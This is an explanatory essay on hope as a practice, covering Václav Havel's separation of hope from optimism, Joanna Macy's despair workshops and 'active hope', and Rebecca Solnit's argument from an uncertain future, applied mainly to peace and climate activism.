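# Hope as a practice in climate and AI risk movements

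## Havel's distinction between hope and optimism (1985–86)

Hope as a practice means choosing an aim and acting for it repeatedly, whatever one thinks the chance of success is. In ordinary speech, a hopeful person usually expects things to go well, so the idea depends on separating hope from expectation. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright and dissident who became his country's president, did so in a much-quoted passage from the mid-1980s. Joanna Macy, an American Buddhist scholar and activist, went further and held that hope is something we do, and the American essayist Rebecca Solnit made a related case to political activists. Climate campaigners took up the idea. Since about 2022, it has also appeared in the writing of people who fear that artificial intelligence will end in catastrophe, and who often think the odds are bad. Critics suspect that this kind of hope is a comfortable way to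 avoid looking at the odds.

The underlying question is whether someone who thinks failure is likely can still hope, and if so, what that hope consists of.

### Hope and the odds

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a person assigns to a claim. Optimism is the belief that things will probably turn out well, or a credence above 50% in the good outcome. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) also allows a looser sense, in which an optimist only has to think the outcome is more likely than other people conclude from the evidence.) Despair is giving up on an aim as not worth pursuing. People with a low credence in the good outcome often despair, but they don't have to. A doctor can think that a patient will probably die and keep treating them.

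Analytic philosophers usually start from what they call the standard account of hope, on which to hope for an outcome is to want it and to believe that it is possible but not certain. This rules out hoping for what you know you already have, or for something you know is impossible, such as squaring the circle. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, the hoper need only think that the outcome has "some degree of probability, however small".

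Someone who thinks failure likely can hope, at least in a thin sense. Suppose two neighbours both want to stop the closure of the local hospital and both put the chance at 5%. They also agree about how much difference one more volunteer would make, so they don't disagree about the facts. One spends her evenings collecting signatures and pestering councillors. The other has stopped reading about it. On the standard account both of them hope, because both want the hospital to stay open and think it possible. Most people would say that only the first does, or at least that she has something the second has lost, even though both would accept the same odds in a bet on the hospital.

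Ariel Meirav pressed this problem in 2009, and philosophers now call it the despair objection. Two people can have the same desires and beliefs about an outcome, yet one hopes for it while the other despairs. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference, and their candidates include a habit of attention and a decision to treat the odds as good enough to act on. Havel also tried to identify this difference. It is not a forecast, and it is not quite the work either, since the first neighbour might be collecting signatures for pay or because her sister made her promise.

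### The interviews with Hvížďala

Havel had often had occasion to think about hope. Warsaw Pact troops ended the Prague Spring, the Czechoslovak Communists' attempt at reform, in August 1968, and a new leadership under Gustáv Husák then reversed it. Society became apathetic, as Ciżewska-Martyńska recounts in *Hope and Meaning* (2024). The main exception was Charter 77, a declaration defending basic civil rights that 242 people signed in January 1977, after the state had persecuted a rock band called the Plastic People of the Universe. Havel was one of the Charter's three spokesmen. Another was the philosopher Jan Patočka, who died of a brain haemorrhage that March after long police interrogations, according to Capps in *Interpreting Václav Havel*. Havel was jailed for four months.

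In October 1979 a court sentenced Havel to another four and a half years in prison for his part in a committee that defended unjustly prosecuted people. He could write only to his immediate family, and his letters to his wife became the book *Letters to Olga* (Havel Center, *Letters to Olga* page). He wrote many of them in a hard labour camp, where he made steel mesh with a spot welder (EBSCO's guide to the book). The authorities released him in March 1983, ill with a high fever, after nearly four years (dates from Wikipedia, *Letters to Olga*).

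Karel Hvížďala, a Czech journalist living in West Germany, interviewed Václav Havel by underground mail in 1985 and 1986. Havel first answered in writing, but both men thought the result read too much like a set of essays. Hvížďala then sent about fifty questions in one batch, and Havel spent the last week of December alone in a borrowed flat, recording eleven hours of answers. He finished the final version in early June 1986, according to The New York Review of Books. The book's Czech title means "Long-Distance Interrogation". The English edition, published in spring 1990, is titled *Disturbing the Peace*.

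In the book's discussion of hope, Havel speaks of conditions "that seem as hopeless as ours do, here and now". He gave no numerical estimate of his chances, there or earlier.

### What Havel claimed

Havel calls hope "a state of mind, not a state of the world", and says it is "not prognostication". The Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace* page has most of the passage. In the fuller version in Being Fully Human's *Václav Havel* (2011), he adds that he does not think anyone can explain hope as a mere derivative of favourable signs in the world. For Havel, hope does not essentially depend on an estimate of the outcome, so a gloomier estimate need not disturb it. The neighbour with the petition could lower her estimate from 5% to 2% and go on hoping. He is not telling people to ignore the signs or to raise their estimates.

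Havel did see some favourable signs. *The Great Czech Playwright Turned Dissident Turned President Václav Havel on Hope* (Popova, 2019) reprints other extracts from the same interviews, in which he talks about new "islands of self-awareness" and an undercurrent of change in society. In his account, things moved because a few people had already hoped, at the start of what he calls a "hopeless enterprise", which reverses the usual order in which signs of change lead people to hope.

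He then defines hope as "an ability to work for something because it is good". This is the most useful part for anyone who wants to treat hope as a practice, because it ties hope to work. Havel adds "not just because it stands a chance to succeed", and the word "just" allows the chance of success to be one reason among others. He never says that the odds are irrelevant to what a person should do. *Never Hope Against Hope* (1993), a version of the passage that Havel published in Esquire, mentions only an ability "to work for something to succeed". This shorter wording is much weaker because it omits the reason for the work.

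Havel also says that the less promising the situation in which people show hope, the deeper that hope is. This seems right about character, since keeping a petition going took more resolve in Husák's Czechoslovakia than it takes in a country where petitions sometimes work. But it would be a very bad way to choose between causes. If someone with one free evening a week had to choose between two equally good causes, one with a 5% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance, it would only give them a reason to pick the first. Havel does not use it that way, but he gives no other advice about how to choose.

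Havel then says, in the passage's best-known line, that hope is not "the conviction that something will turn out well", but "the certainty that something ...". "Certainty" is a surprising word here, since it makes Havel's hopeful person completely sure that the effort is worth making, while the optimist is only fairly sure of the result.

How much this helps depends on what "makes sense" means. Goodreads' *Disturbing the Peace Quotes* gives the Czech as *má něco smysl*, and *Václav Havel's Meanings* (Danaher and Williams, 2023) glosses the phrase *má to smysl* as "it makes sense", "it has meaning", "it has a purpose" or simply "it matters". The differences are important to someone who sees a 5% chance of success. If an effort makes sense because of its purpose, and the purpose is to keep the hospital open, then a failed effort has missed its purpose and the odds are relevant again. If it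 makes sense because it matters, it can matter in ways that don't depend on success. A letter protesting against a friend's conviction may not shorten the sentence, but it puts on record that the trial was a fraud and shows the friend's family that somebody noticed. A lot of dissident work was of this kind, which is probably why the line sounds so natural coming from Havel. Other work, such as bailing out a sinking boat, achieves little if it fails.

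Havel's view differs considerably from the standard account, on which a person always hopes *that* something will happen. Gabriel Marcel, a French philosopher of an earlier generation, had already distinguished "I hope that..." from plain "I hope", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a sick man. If the man hopes to be well by a certain date, he risks despair when the date passes. He has what Marcel calls absolute hope if he sees that not everything is lost even if no cure comes. Ciżewska-Martyńska hears echoes of Marcel in Havel's prison letters. This kind of hope is very robust because it doesn't depend on a particular result, but a person who hopes this way needs something other than disappointment to show them that a plan is not working.

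### Having hope and practising it

"Either we have hope within us or we don't," Havel says in the same passage. This is awkward for anyone who wants to teach hope or keep it up as a discipline. If Havel is right, advice seems useless to people who lack hope. He still held this view in 1995, when he said much the same at a conference in Hiroshima and added that we have hope or lack it "quite independently of the state of affairs immediately around us".

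Some of Havel's other remarks make hope sound more like something a person can practise. In the Esquire version, he tells readers that each of them must find hope within themselves and cannot delegate the job, and finding is at least something a person can try to do. He also calls hope an "ability" to work for something, and abilities tend to grow with use. In a 1992 speech, discussed by Ciżewska-Martyńska, he distinguished good and bad ways of waiting. Under communism, he said, people had deceived themselves by waiting for Godot, the character who never arrives in Samuel Beckett's play. Good waiting is the patience of someone who has acted, by sowing a seed, and trusts that it will one day come up. Havel even kept to a discipline of sorts in prison, although he did not call it hope. In a letter of September 1980, he describes a deliberate programme of "self-care" for his health and "steadiness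 of nerve".

The most charitable way to reconcile Havel's remarks is to treat hope as a condition that people find in themselves and then show in what they do. Practice can express hope and perhaps keep it alive, but Havel offers no method for readers who find none in themselves.

Leszek Kołakowski, a Polish philosopher who went into exile after 1968, is in some ways a better precursor of hope as a practice than Havel. On Ciżewska-Martyńska's reading, he saw hope as a decision and a means to an end. In his 1971 essay "Hope and Hopelessness", he told Polish intellectuals that their despair was a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because whether a movement for change was possible depended to a considerable degree on people believing in it. This is an argument about the odds. If enough people believe in the movement, its chance of success rises, say from 5% to 10%. The argument therefore offers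 little to a lone person whose attitude will never influence anybody else. Havel's argument would hold even if belief had no effect on anything, but it offers little to someone who doubts that the effort is worth making in the first place.

### Hope from "elsewhere"

Havel says that the deepest hope is something we get "as it were, from 'elsewhere'". Popova takes this "elsewhere" to be the hearts of citizens, a reading that is attractive especially to people without religious beliefs. However, the extracts she quotes in support are about how rulers respond to the mood of the people they rule. In the passage on hope itself, Havel says that hope's deepest roots are in the transcendental, though he, unlike Christians, cannot say anything about it. In Hiroshima he claimed more bluntly that neither hope nor responsibility has any meaning without the experience of the transcendental.

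Havel was not quite a Christian. In *That Old-Time Religion*, a review from a Christian point of view, Ericson recounts that Hvížďala asked Havel about a rumour that he had become a Catholic. Havel said no, because conversion would have meant replacing an uncertain "something" with an unambiguous personal God. He did believe that "nothing disappears forever". He also writes about deciding whether to pay for a short tram ride when nobody is there to see. He describes the decision as a conversation with someone who knows and remembers everything, but he declines to call this someone God.

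This belief matters to Havel's account of hope. In September 1981 he wrote to his wife from a prison hospital bed that people need to feel that their lives are "known about" and that they are somewhere "valued and given meaning". Danaher and Williams open their book with the letter. If everything is permanently recorded, a failed effort is not lost, and it is much easier to be certain that the effort made sense however it turned out.

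A secular reader can keep more of Havel's idea of hope than one might expect. Nobody needs to believe in the transcendental to separate a forecast from an aim, or to work for something because it is good. *The Faith by Václav Havel*, a study of his religious thought, compares what Havel calls the "absolute horizon" to Kant's categorical imperative, a moral law that binds people whatever they happen to want. A person can accept that kind of duty without supposing that anyone is listening. This would still be a partial reading of Havel, because the study also describes the horizon as something like a friend with whom one can talk.

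Philosophers disagree about how much of Havel's view a reader can leave out. The American pragmatist Richard Rorty appreciated what Havel and Patočka had done for democracy and civil rights but criticised their philosophical approach to politics, as Mori reports in *Pursuit of Happiness e speranza post-moderna* (2022). Patrick Deneen, a political theorist, replied that Rorty had misunderstood Havel's hope, since Havel did acknowledge transcendence and only doubted that humans could fully comprehend it. Deneen seems to be right about Havel, but readers can still accept one part of a view without the rest. If they leave out the transcendence, they lose the certainty and must rely on a fallible judgement that the effort is worth making even if it fails. They need reasons for that judgement, such as the people the effort helps along the way. Such reasons are easier to find for a petition than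 for an attempt to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to remember the attempt.

### The effect of 1989

In November 1988, Havel still had to visit the prime minister's office to explain his plans for a history symposium, as The New York Review of Books reported at the time. On 21 February 1990, he addressed the US Congress as president of Czechoslovakia. He had been under arrest less than four months earlier, according to the Havel Center's *Testament of our Revolution*. *Disturbing the Peace* appeared in English that spring, so its first English-language readers encountered the passage on hope just after his seemingly hopeless cause had succeeded.

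This surely helped to make it famous, but it doesn't show that hope of Havel's kind works, as people are tempted to conclude. In his New Year address of January 1990, part of which 2Celsius has reposted, Havel said that events in Czechoslovakia would scarcely have happened without the changes in the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and East Germany. The years of stubborn work did help once change became possible. In an interview with the Bush Center, he recalled that people from the Charter helped to form Civic Forum, the movement that negotiated with the regime, and gave it some improvised leadership. But they had not made change possible themselves, and in a different decade the same work might have achieved nothing.

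People who hoped just as strongly and lost are quoted much less often. This is somewhat ironic because, as Five Books' *Disturbing the Peace* notes, Havel ends the interviews by passing on a warning from the philosopher Václav Bělohradský that opponents of the regime who felt defeated should not let themselves be herded into the victors' histories. Patočka is the obvious example. He died more than twelve years before the revolution, when the Charter was barely two months old and its signatories were in and out of police stations. If Havel is right, Patočka's work for it made exactly as much sense on the day he died as it did after November 1989. A reader who finds that hard to accept is probably relying more on the victory than on Havel's argument.

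## Macy's despair workshops and active hope (late 1970s to 2025)

Unlike Havel, Joanna Macy offered a method for people who find no hope in themselves. She developed it after a difficult period that began in 1977, when she spent a day at a symposium of the Cousteau Society, a marine conservation group, and came away believing that people were destroying the natural world everywhere. According to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, she could not talk to friends or family about it for more than a year, and could not bear anyone trying to cheer her up.

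In the Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026), the environmental scholar Stephanie Kaza, who worked with Macy, recalls a workshop for academics at which Macy dropped her script and asked the participants what they were really feeling for the world. This grew into what Macy called "despair work," which she described in a pamphlet. Activists in Europe, where the United States was stationing new nuclear missiles, photocopied the pamphlet and passed on thousands of copies.

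Macy used "despair" to mean the dread and grief of someone who thinks the world may be dying. A person can feel this without having given up, and despair work was meant to keep the feeling from turning into resignation.

### From nuclear war to ecology

The first public workshop took place in 1978, according to *The Work That Reconnects*, a page on Joanna Macy's website. Fear of nuclear war brought many of the early participants. *From Despair to Empowerment*, a history by the Work That Reconnects network, which supports the workshops today, credits Macy, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey with observing that people who shared their fear and anguish in a group became more ready to act. They named their process Despair and Empowerment work. Facilitators set up a support group, Interhelp, and in 1983 Macy published a handbook for them, *Despair and Personal Power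 in the Nuclear Age*.

In 1985 Macy and John Seed devised a ritual for Australian rainforest activists, and the workshops broadened to include the ideas of deep ecology, a philosophy that centres on the whole biosphere rather than on human beings. *Coming Back to Life* (1998), by Macy and Molly Young Brown, set out the theory and more than sixty exercises. Around then the method got its present name, the Work That Reconnects, which Macy's husband Fran suggested.

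The phrase "active hope" came later, when Chris Johnstone, a British resilience trainer who had run the workshops for years, wanted to reach people who would never go to one. He began interviewing Macy when she stayed with him in Bristol in 2008, and the conversations became *Active Hope* (2012). They revised it heavily in 2022. Macy died in July 2025, aged 96. By April 2026 the book was out in 19 languages, Johnstone told the Mind & Life Podcast. The network had about 200 member facilitators, but nobody knows how many others there are, since anyone may use the exercises without registering.

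### Why talk about it at all

Johnstone and Macy think campaigners often mistake inaction for ignorance and so supply more facts. Many people already know how bad things are, but they are caught between fear of what is coming and fear of how they would feel if they admitted it. When the second fear is stronger, they keep quiet, and others who notice keep quiet too. Each time someone avoids the subject, they also become a little less confident that they could cope with it, which makes them more likely to avoid it again, until they feel very little about this or anything else.

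Macy's doctoral thesis compared early Buddhist teaching with general systems theory, and her explanation of distress about the world draws on both. She took the negative feedback loop from systems theory. In such a loop, a system detects that it has strayed off course and corrects itself, as when a person feels cold and puts on a jacket. On this view, alarm and grief about the world alert a society that something is wrong, and a society that suppresses them will not correct itself. She took from Buddhism a high regard for compassion, in the literal sense of suffering with others. Distress about distant forests or strangers' children then looks like a sign of health, because it shows that a person is still connected to them.

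Johnstone and Macy give several reasons why saying distress aloud should help. Holding feelings down takes energy, which people get back when they stop. They are relieved to find that others feel the same. They also take in the bad news properly, much as mourners have to accept a loss and feel it before they can find a way forward. The last, more metaphysical reason is that people discover they are not really separate from the world that hurts them, and acting for it stops feeling like a sacrifice. Saying it aloud changes what the distress means to the person who has it, but *The Work That Reconnects*, an extract from *Active Hope*, acknowledges that the distress doesn't go away.

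The claim about silence is easy to believe, since nuclear war is hard to bring up in conversation. The jacket comparison is weaker. A cold person can put on a jacket and know within minutes whether it worked, but someone frightened by nuclear arsenals has no such remedy, and the fear can last long after they notice it. The feedback theory therefore gives a good reason to listen to distress, but it doesn't explain what to do next or show that people will do it. Johnstone, in *Gaian psychology in practice*, cites research from 1986 in which people who confronted a traumatic event had better health afterwards. This is encouraging, but the finding concerns health rather than political action.

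### The four stages of a workshop

A workshop can last an evening or a month, but it always goes through four stages in the same order. Facilitators call the sequence a spiral because people are meant to repeat it.

The first stage is gratitude. In a common exercise called "open sentences", people sit in pairs and the facilitator gives them the beginning of a sentence. One person finishes it aloud and keeps talking while the other listens without interrupting. At this stage the sentences are about what people are thankful for or what gets them out of bed in the morning. Facilitators put gratitude first because they think it steadies people for what follows. It also leads there naturally. Someone who starts by describing how much they love swimming in the bay, for example, will soon get to the factory polluting it.

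The second stage is honouring pain for the world, which Macy's website calls the hinge of the workshop. In one version, the group sits around bowls of water. For about half an hour, anyone can go into the middle and say what they are grieving for while the others watch and listen. *Alchemizing Sorrow Into Deep Determination* (Hamilton, 2022) describes a climate activist, called Nic in the paper, who went up, began to talk about the loss of biodiversity and broke down in tears. Nic cried again while telling the story in an interview, described it as one of the most powerful experiences of their life, and said that the sorrow had turned into "passion and deep determination".

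In the next stage, "seeing with new eyes", participants try to look at their situation from outside their own lives. The best-known exercise is the Council of All Beings, a ritual that Macy and Seed devised in 1985. Each participant speaks to the circle as another living thing, such as a hawk. In other exercises, people speak for an ancestor or for someone not yet born. Macy, by all accounts a very theatrical teacher, enjoyed the dramatic side of this work.

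In the last stage, going forth, each participant chooses an action, which may be very small, and tells the group about it. The seven-week online version from Active Hope Training adds planning tools and ways to prevent burnout.

### Active hope in three steps

The book condenses this into something a person can do alone and in much less time. Its website, Active Hope, begins with two meanings of the word "hope". One is hopefulness, the belief that the outcome we prefer is reasonably likely. The other is simply desire, knowing what we would love to happen. Active hope starts from the second and has three steps:

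1. Take in a clear view of reality.
2. Identify what you hope for, as a direction you want things to move in or as values you want to see expressed.
3. Take a step that moves you or your situation in that direction.

Johnstone and Macy compare active hope to tai chi or gardening, something people do rather than have. They disagree with Havel, who thought we either have hope within us or we don't.

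Suppose the neighbour who was collecting signatures to save the local hospital has joined a dozen other campaigners, and the health authority votes in two months. For the first step, they find out how such votes usually go, and learn that authorities closed 19 of the last 20 hospitals in this position. They know of nothing that makes theirs special, so they put their chance at about 5%. They also learn that the authority is mostly worried about the cost of night cover, and that the last bus to the next hospital leaves at six. For the second step, they name what they want, which is for the hospital to stay open and for people without cars to be able to see a doctor at night. For the third, two of them ask nurses to speak at the hearing, and another writes to the bus company about a later service. If the vote goes against them, they return to the first step and take the result into account.

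Johnstone and Macy say that the practice "doesn't require our optimism", meaning that no one has to believe at any point that they will win. If people need to feel hopeful before they act, they will do nothing about problems where the outlook is poor. So Johnstone and Macy let intention guide them, and advise against "weighing our chances and proceeding only when we feel hopeful".

That phrase treats weighing the chances and waiting to feel hopeful as one habit, but they are better kept separate. The campaigners can proceed without feeling hopeful, but they still have to weigh their chances to choose a step. If another petition would raise the odds from 5% to 5.5%, and the nurses' testimony would raise them to 8%, they should spend their evenings on the testimony. Their hope doesn't depend on the odds, though how they act on it depends on them quite a lot.

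The second step also carries a risk. "Values we'd like to see expressed" is broad enough to include showing that somebody objected, and a group with that aim succeeds just by turning up. That may be a good aim when the hospital really is lost, but a group that falls back on it whenever the odds get worse will never find out that its tactics are bad.

Macy had little patience with the word "hope", though it was in her book's title. Jess Serrante, a friend and student who recorded a podcast series with her, told Tricycle that the episode on hope was the hardest to make and took three scripts. Whenever Serrante raised the subject, Macy wanted to talk about courage. She said that if there were even the tiniest possibility of changing something, of course she would give herself to it. Like Havel's praise of hope in unpromising situations, this is hard to fault as a statement of devotion but is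 little help in choosing between causes.

### What a clear view requires

Johnstone and Macy give no probabilities, but their first step requires people to base their credences on the evidence. The rest of the method makes this easier. Someone who needs at least an even chance of success before acting has a strong motive to believe the odds are that good. The hospital campaigners have no such motive, because they will be at the hearing anyway. Grief shouldn't lower a person's credences either, since someone who has just wept over a dying reef has learned how much they care about it but has no new evidence about whether it will survive.

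Macy and Johnstone met this standard fairly well themselves. Their 2012 book contrasted three stories about the present: "Business as Usual", in which things carry on much as before; the "Great Unraveling", in which ecosystems and societies fall apart; and the "Great Turning", a shift to a society that sustains life. In 2012 they still thought people might prevent a catastrophic collapse if they acted in time. By 2022, Johnstone says, they thought the collapse was already unfolding, and readers were telling him that the Great Turning sounded like a fairy tale. So they rewrote that story, and readers of the new edition consider what the Great Turning would look like if it were happening through them now.

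The revision seems to have been an honest response to the evidence. It also seems to have replaced something like a forecast with a question about how to act, which no future event can contradict.

Other parts of Macy's teaching are harder to reconcile with a clear view. Her website says that we are free to choose which "version of reality", or story about the world, we value and want to serve. That phrase blurs choosing which story to serve with choosing which one is coming true, and people can only do the first. Serrante says that all three stories are happening at once and are equally real. No doubt there are examples of each, but a few food co-ops do not offset a warming ocean, so someone who wants to see clearly also has to ask how large each one is.

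The workshop is not much help with the first step of active hope, which is to take a clear view of reality. Johnstone and Macy describe voicing concerns as hearing ourselves say what we already know, and the others in the circle only listen. If a man says that humanity will be extinct in ten years, nobody will ask where he got the figure. Listening without questioning is kind to people who are grieving, but it leaves factual errors uncorrected. Participants have to check their facts elsewhere, with newspapers, statistics and people who disagree with them.

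### The research

Studies of the workshops are few and small, and most are by people who run or have attended the workshops. Johnstone's is the most useful, partly because he began it after realising in the early 1990s that he did not know whether the workshops did any good. A year after each residential workshop he ran between December 1992 and November 1993, he sent a questionnaire to everyone who had attended. He got replies from 31 of the 40 people, which is a very good response rate.

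More than 90% of those who replied said the workshop had strengthened their feeling that they could make a difference, and over half said it had done so "quite a lot" or "very deeply". More than 80% said it had changed their life in some way. Six of the 31 reported some harm, though for three of them it was only slight. One woman marked the workshop as both very deeply harmful and very deeply healing. It had brought up a private grief, and she left early and later went into therapy. Johnstone says he did the study more out of curiosity than for academic rigour. Its main gap is that he asked six questions about feelings, connection, healing, harm and life changes in general, but none about what people had done in the year since.

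The evidence from the online course is weaker, although the numbers are larger. More than 12,000 people have engaged with the course, and a little over 400, about one in thirty, have finished it and filled in a survey. Over 90% of those respondents reported significantly more motivation to make a difference, but the survey presumably missed people who lost interest and dropped out.

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Hamilton's study, the most careful of these, interviewed 17 people in Britain between November 2017 and August 2018. Thirteen had done the workshops or an Active Hope group. The other four, who worked together at a broadcaster, had taken a one-day course in carbon literacy that touched briefly on emotions. The Active Hope participants said they were less afraid of the subject after facing it. One had become a vegetarian and was reconsidering flying. But Hamilton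 also found that insight was not enough to sustain action when people had no group or workplace in which to use it. One of the four from the broadcaster, who had not done the workshops, later joined the protest movement Extinction Rebellion out of anger that her employer had not followed anything up, though hers is only one case.

In *Exploring the effects of Joanna Macy's "The Work that Reconnects" (WTR)*, Landaeta Farizo (2023) reports six interviews about a 2019 retreat in Chile that he also attended. Participants spoke of taking more responsibility for nature, and half noticed a change in their relationships. He concludes that human identity extends beyond the individual body, a broad claim to base on six interviews. For *What Benefits Do Men Experience Through the Work That Reconnects*, Brown (2020) interviewed ten white men who had been to men-only retreats. Its title assumes that men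 benefit, and Macy's co-author Molly Young Brown sat on the committee that approved the dissertation. Still, the dissertation has a chapter on the men's doubts and complaints, including concerns about homophobia and racial division. *Activating Hope in the Midst of Crisis* (Hathaway, 2017) adds a case study with young adults.

*No one talks about it* (Pigott, Nuuttila and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops for academics, developed at Swansea University around Macy's four stages. The pilot had 16 participants, including the organisers, and two online rounds had 11 and 15. In the central exercise, people took turns completing a sentence about their greatest fear for the future, without proposing solutions. Several were surprised and glad to learn that their colleagues cared, which fits what Macy says about silence. The organisers had no research budget and used no formal method. A couple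 of people left after the first day, and ten participants gave written feedback.

Other researchers have barely noticed the method. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* found two papers that referred to Macy's groups. Johnstone says universities in Britain, Ireland and Canada are now studying it, mainly with young people.

None of the completed studies compared participants with similar people who had not yet taken part. Researchers could do this fairly easily if a popular course put half its applicants on a waiting list. After six months, they could ask everyone how many meetings they had attended and how many hours they had volunteered.

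### Objections, and what facilitators reply

Without such a comparison, it is hard to answer the complaint that participants select themselves. People who spend a weekend talking about the state of the planet are already worried, and many would probably have acted without the workshop. Hamilton notes that earlier studies found the benefits mostly among people who were already active. Her own 17 Active Hope interviewees were all white, and most had a habit such as meditation.

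Facilitators take the last point seriously. Shayontoni Ghosh, who works for the network in India, told the Mind & Life Podcast that people can see the method as "white nonsense" or as something for the rich. She cited a group that has spent years revising the exercises, and small grants for facilitators in countries such as Pakistan and Nepal. In some places she has to advertise very vaguely, because a workshop that openly criticised the local government would bring the police. These efforts may well change who attends, but they can't show how those people would have fared without the workshops.

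Others are put off by the spirituality. In an essay also called *Active Hope*, Crawford recalls an exercise from a weekend with Macy. About thirty people walked around the room, stopped, took the hands of whoever was nearest and looked into their eyes while Macy talked about how precious and unique this being was. Later a young rabbi said the exercise had made her realise that the earth loves us. Crawford was very moved, but many people would have wanted to leave.

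Phoebe Tickell, a former scientist whom Macy mentored, found that the language of grief and despair did not have the effect she wanted in councils and companies. She built a version with shorter exercises and much less mourning, and turned the Council of All Beings into a way for officials to consider other species when making decisions, which delighted Macy. A secular reader can adapt the theory in a similar way, since distress can be useful information whether or not the Earth is feeling it through us. But nobody knows which parts of the workshops matter. Landaeta Farizo suspects that much of their effect comes from the ritual, and if he is right, the versions that suit an office may be the least effective.

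The remaining objection is that people go home feeling better but achieve no more than before. Johnstone's figures give it some support. His participants rated healing highest among the benefits, and more than 75% chose one of the top two answers for it, compared with just over half for the feeling that they could make a difference. Kaza replies that the work is meant to motivate people, not calm them, but she also thinks researchers can't sensibly try to measure how well it changes the world. Tickell admits the danger of wellbeing exercises without the "moral fire" to act.

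Their better reply is that the workshops help activists keep going. Nic was already an activist and had wanted a way to cope and stay involved. After the workshop, Nic carried on and began running similar sessions for other campaigners. The workshop achieved a good deal if Nic would otherwise have burned out, even though Nic did nothing new right afterwards. If Nic would have carried on anyway, its benefit was emotional release and some company.

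## Solnit's argument from uncertainty, and hope as a discipline (2003–2026)

Rebecca Solnit offers an argument rather than exercises. She wrote it in the spring of 2003 for people who had marched against the invasion of Iraq, failed to stop it and decided that they never win. The political website TomDispatch posted her essay, "Acts of Hope", on 19 May. Readers emailed it to each other, alternative weeklies pirated it, and Solnit expanded it into a short book, *Hope in the Dark* (2004). She set out the argument most clearly in a foreword she wrote in 2015 for the third edition.

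The title of Solnit's *Hope in the Dark* comes from Virginia Woolf, who wrote in her journal in January 1915 that the future is dark, which is on the whole "the best thing the future can ...". Solnit takes "dark" to mean inscrutable, not terrible.

### The argument step by step

Solnit starts from the claim that the future is open. She points out that a month before the Berlin Wall fell, almost nobody expected the Soviet bloc to collapse. In her view, optimists and pessimists both think they know the ending, which gives them a reason not to act. Optimists believe everything will be fine without their help, and pessimists believe their help would be wasted. Pessimists "let themselves off the hook", as she put it to Tricycle. People who admit that they don't know the ending lose this excuse. They may be able to change it, alone or with several million others. For Solnit, hope is the belief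 that what they do matters, even though they can't know in advance how or when.

This is an unusually strong sense of "optimism". Solnit's optimist puts the chance of success close to 100%, and her pessimist puts it close to 0%. A campaigner who gives her side a 70% chance is an optimist in the ordinary sense, but she knows she could lose and has every reason to keep working. Solnit recognized these intermediate cases, writing in the 2003 essay, "There are probabilities and likelihoods, but there are no guarantees." But her argument is about the two extremes, and few careful forecasters would hold either view.

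This kind of hope also isn't clearly something people do. Solnit calls it "not a substitute for action, only a basis for it", so in 2015 it was still a belief that made action reasonable.

Solnit also has a theory about why activists like despair. If they are bound to lose, they don't have to do much except pose as "beautiful losers", and bringing bad news gives them some authority. Her account is sharp and often funny, but people can have all these motives and still be right. Her comic example is the fear of overpopulation, which in her view outlived the evidence for it. She cites an estimate that world population would peak in about 2025. It is still rising, which supports her doubts about forecasts more than it supports her example.

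### Two delayed victories

Solnit thinks people despair when they forget how much has changed, which is why much of the book is history. She likes cases where people made a difference but could not see it at the time.

One of Solnit's stories concerns Women Strike for Peace, which campaigned against above-ground nuclear tests in the early 1960s, when radioactive fallout was turning up in breast milk and baby teeth. One of the women remembered feeling foolish as she stood in the rain outside the Kennedy White House. Years later she heard Benjamin Spock, who wrote a hugely popular guide to baby care and had become a leading campaigner on the issue, say he was won over when he saw a small group of women protesting in the rain at the White House. He thought that if they cared so much, he should give the matter more consideration.

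This anecdote is weak evidence. Solnit is retelling something she once read, and nobody can check whether Spock saw that group on that morning. If he did, the protest gained the movement one famous supporter, which is far less than a ban on testing. Still, the woman judged the protest futile while she was standing in it, when she was in a very poor position to tell.

Solnit took part in the other case herself. In the late 1980s thousands of people protested at the Nevada Test Site, where the United States tested its nuclear bombs. The protests did not close it, but on 27 February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov went on live television and, instead of his poems, read a manifesto demanding the closure of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. Five thousand people came to the meeting he called at the Writers' Union the next day and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk Antinuclear Movement.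 The Soviet site later closed.

The evidence of influence is much stronger here, because the Kazakhs put Nevada in the name of their movement. It is harder to say how much the movement contributed to closing the test site. Solnit notes that Suleimenov had an audience because Kazakhs loved poets, and within three years the Soviet Union, which ran the site, had collapsed.

Nobody in Nevada could have planned for a poet on Kazakh television, so the case doesn't help activists choose between protests. Unforeseen consequences can also be bad. Solnit compares history to the weather, where the flap of a butterfly's wings can change a storm on another continent, but the flap is as likely to cause a storm as to prevent one. Distant effects are a reason to act only if good ones are more likely than bad ones. Good effects were probably more likely in Nevada, because a protest against nuclear tests would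 sooner inspire other protests than more tests.

### From the war to the climate, and AI

Solnit applied the argument to global warming in *The Most Important Thing We Can Do to Fight Climate Change Is Try* (2015), an essay for The Nation. She and the storyteller Thelma Young Lutunatabua later started Not Too Late, a website and series of talks for people in despair about the climate. In 2023 they published a book of the same name, with pieces by activists, experts and journalists.

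In DeSmog's *Hope Amid Climate Chaos*, an interview from shortly before the book came out, Solnit distinguished naive hope from false hope. Naive hope is optimism, the belief that everything will work out. False hope comes from cynics who promote solutions they don't expect to work. She named public concern about the climate as the movement's biggest victory, ahead of the Paris Agreement and the campaign to make institutions sell their fossil fuel investments.

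Her fullest restatement is *Why climate despair is a luxury* (2023), first printed in the New Statesman in October 2022. There she argues that a warning such as "You could be annihilated" leaves room to act. The prophecy "You will be annihilated" discourages people, which makes the annihilation more likely. Her example is the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which was stopped in early 2021 after armchair experts had said it never would be. She adds that "misplaced hope leads to fruitless effort". A swift and heroic effort could stabilise the temperature, for instance, but the ice sheets would go on melting and the seas would go on rising for centuries. This concession is important because people have to estimate what is possible in order to tell which hopes are misplaced, and uncertainty about the future doesn't help them do that.

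By November 2024, just after Donald Trump's second election victory, Solnit was claiming less for hope. Hope "does not mean saying that we can defeat it", she wrote in an essay later reprinted in *One Long Year Later* (2026), in her newsletter Meditations in Emergency. "It just means saying we will keep showing up." She had treated hope in 2015 as a belief about whether actions matter, but here she treats it as a commitment that even someone who expects to lose can make.

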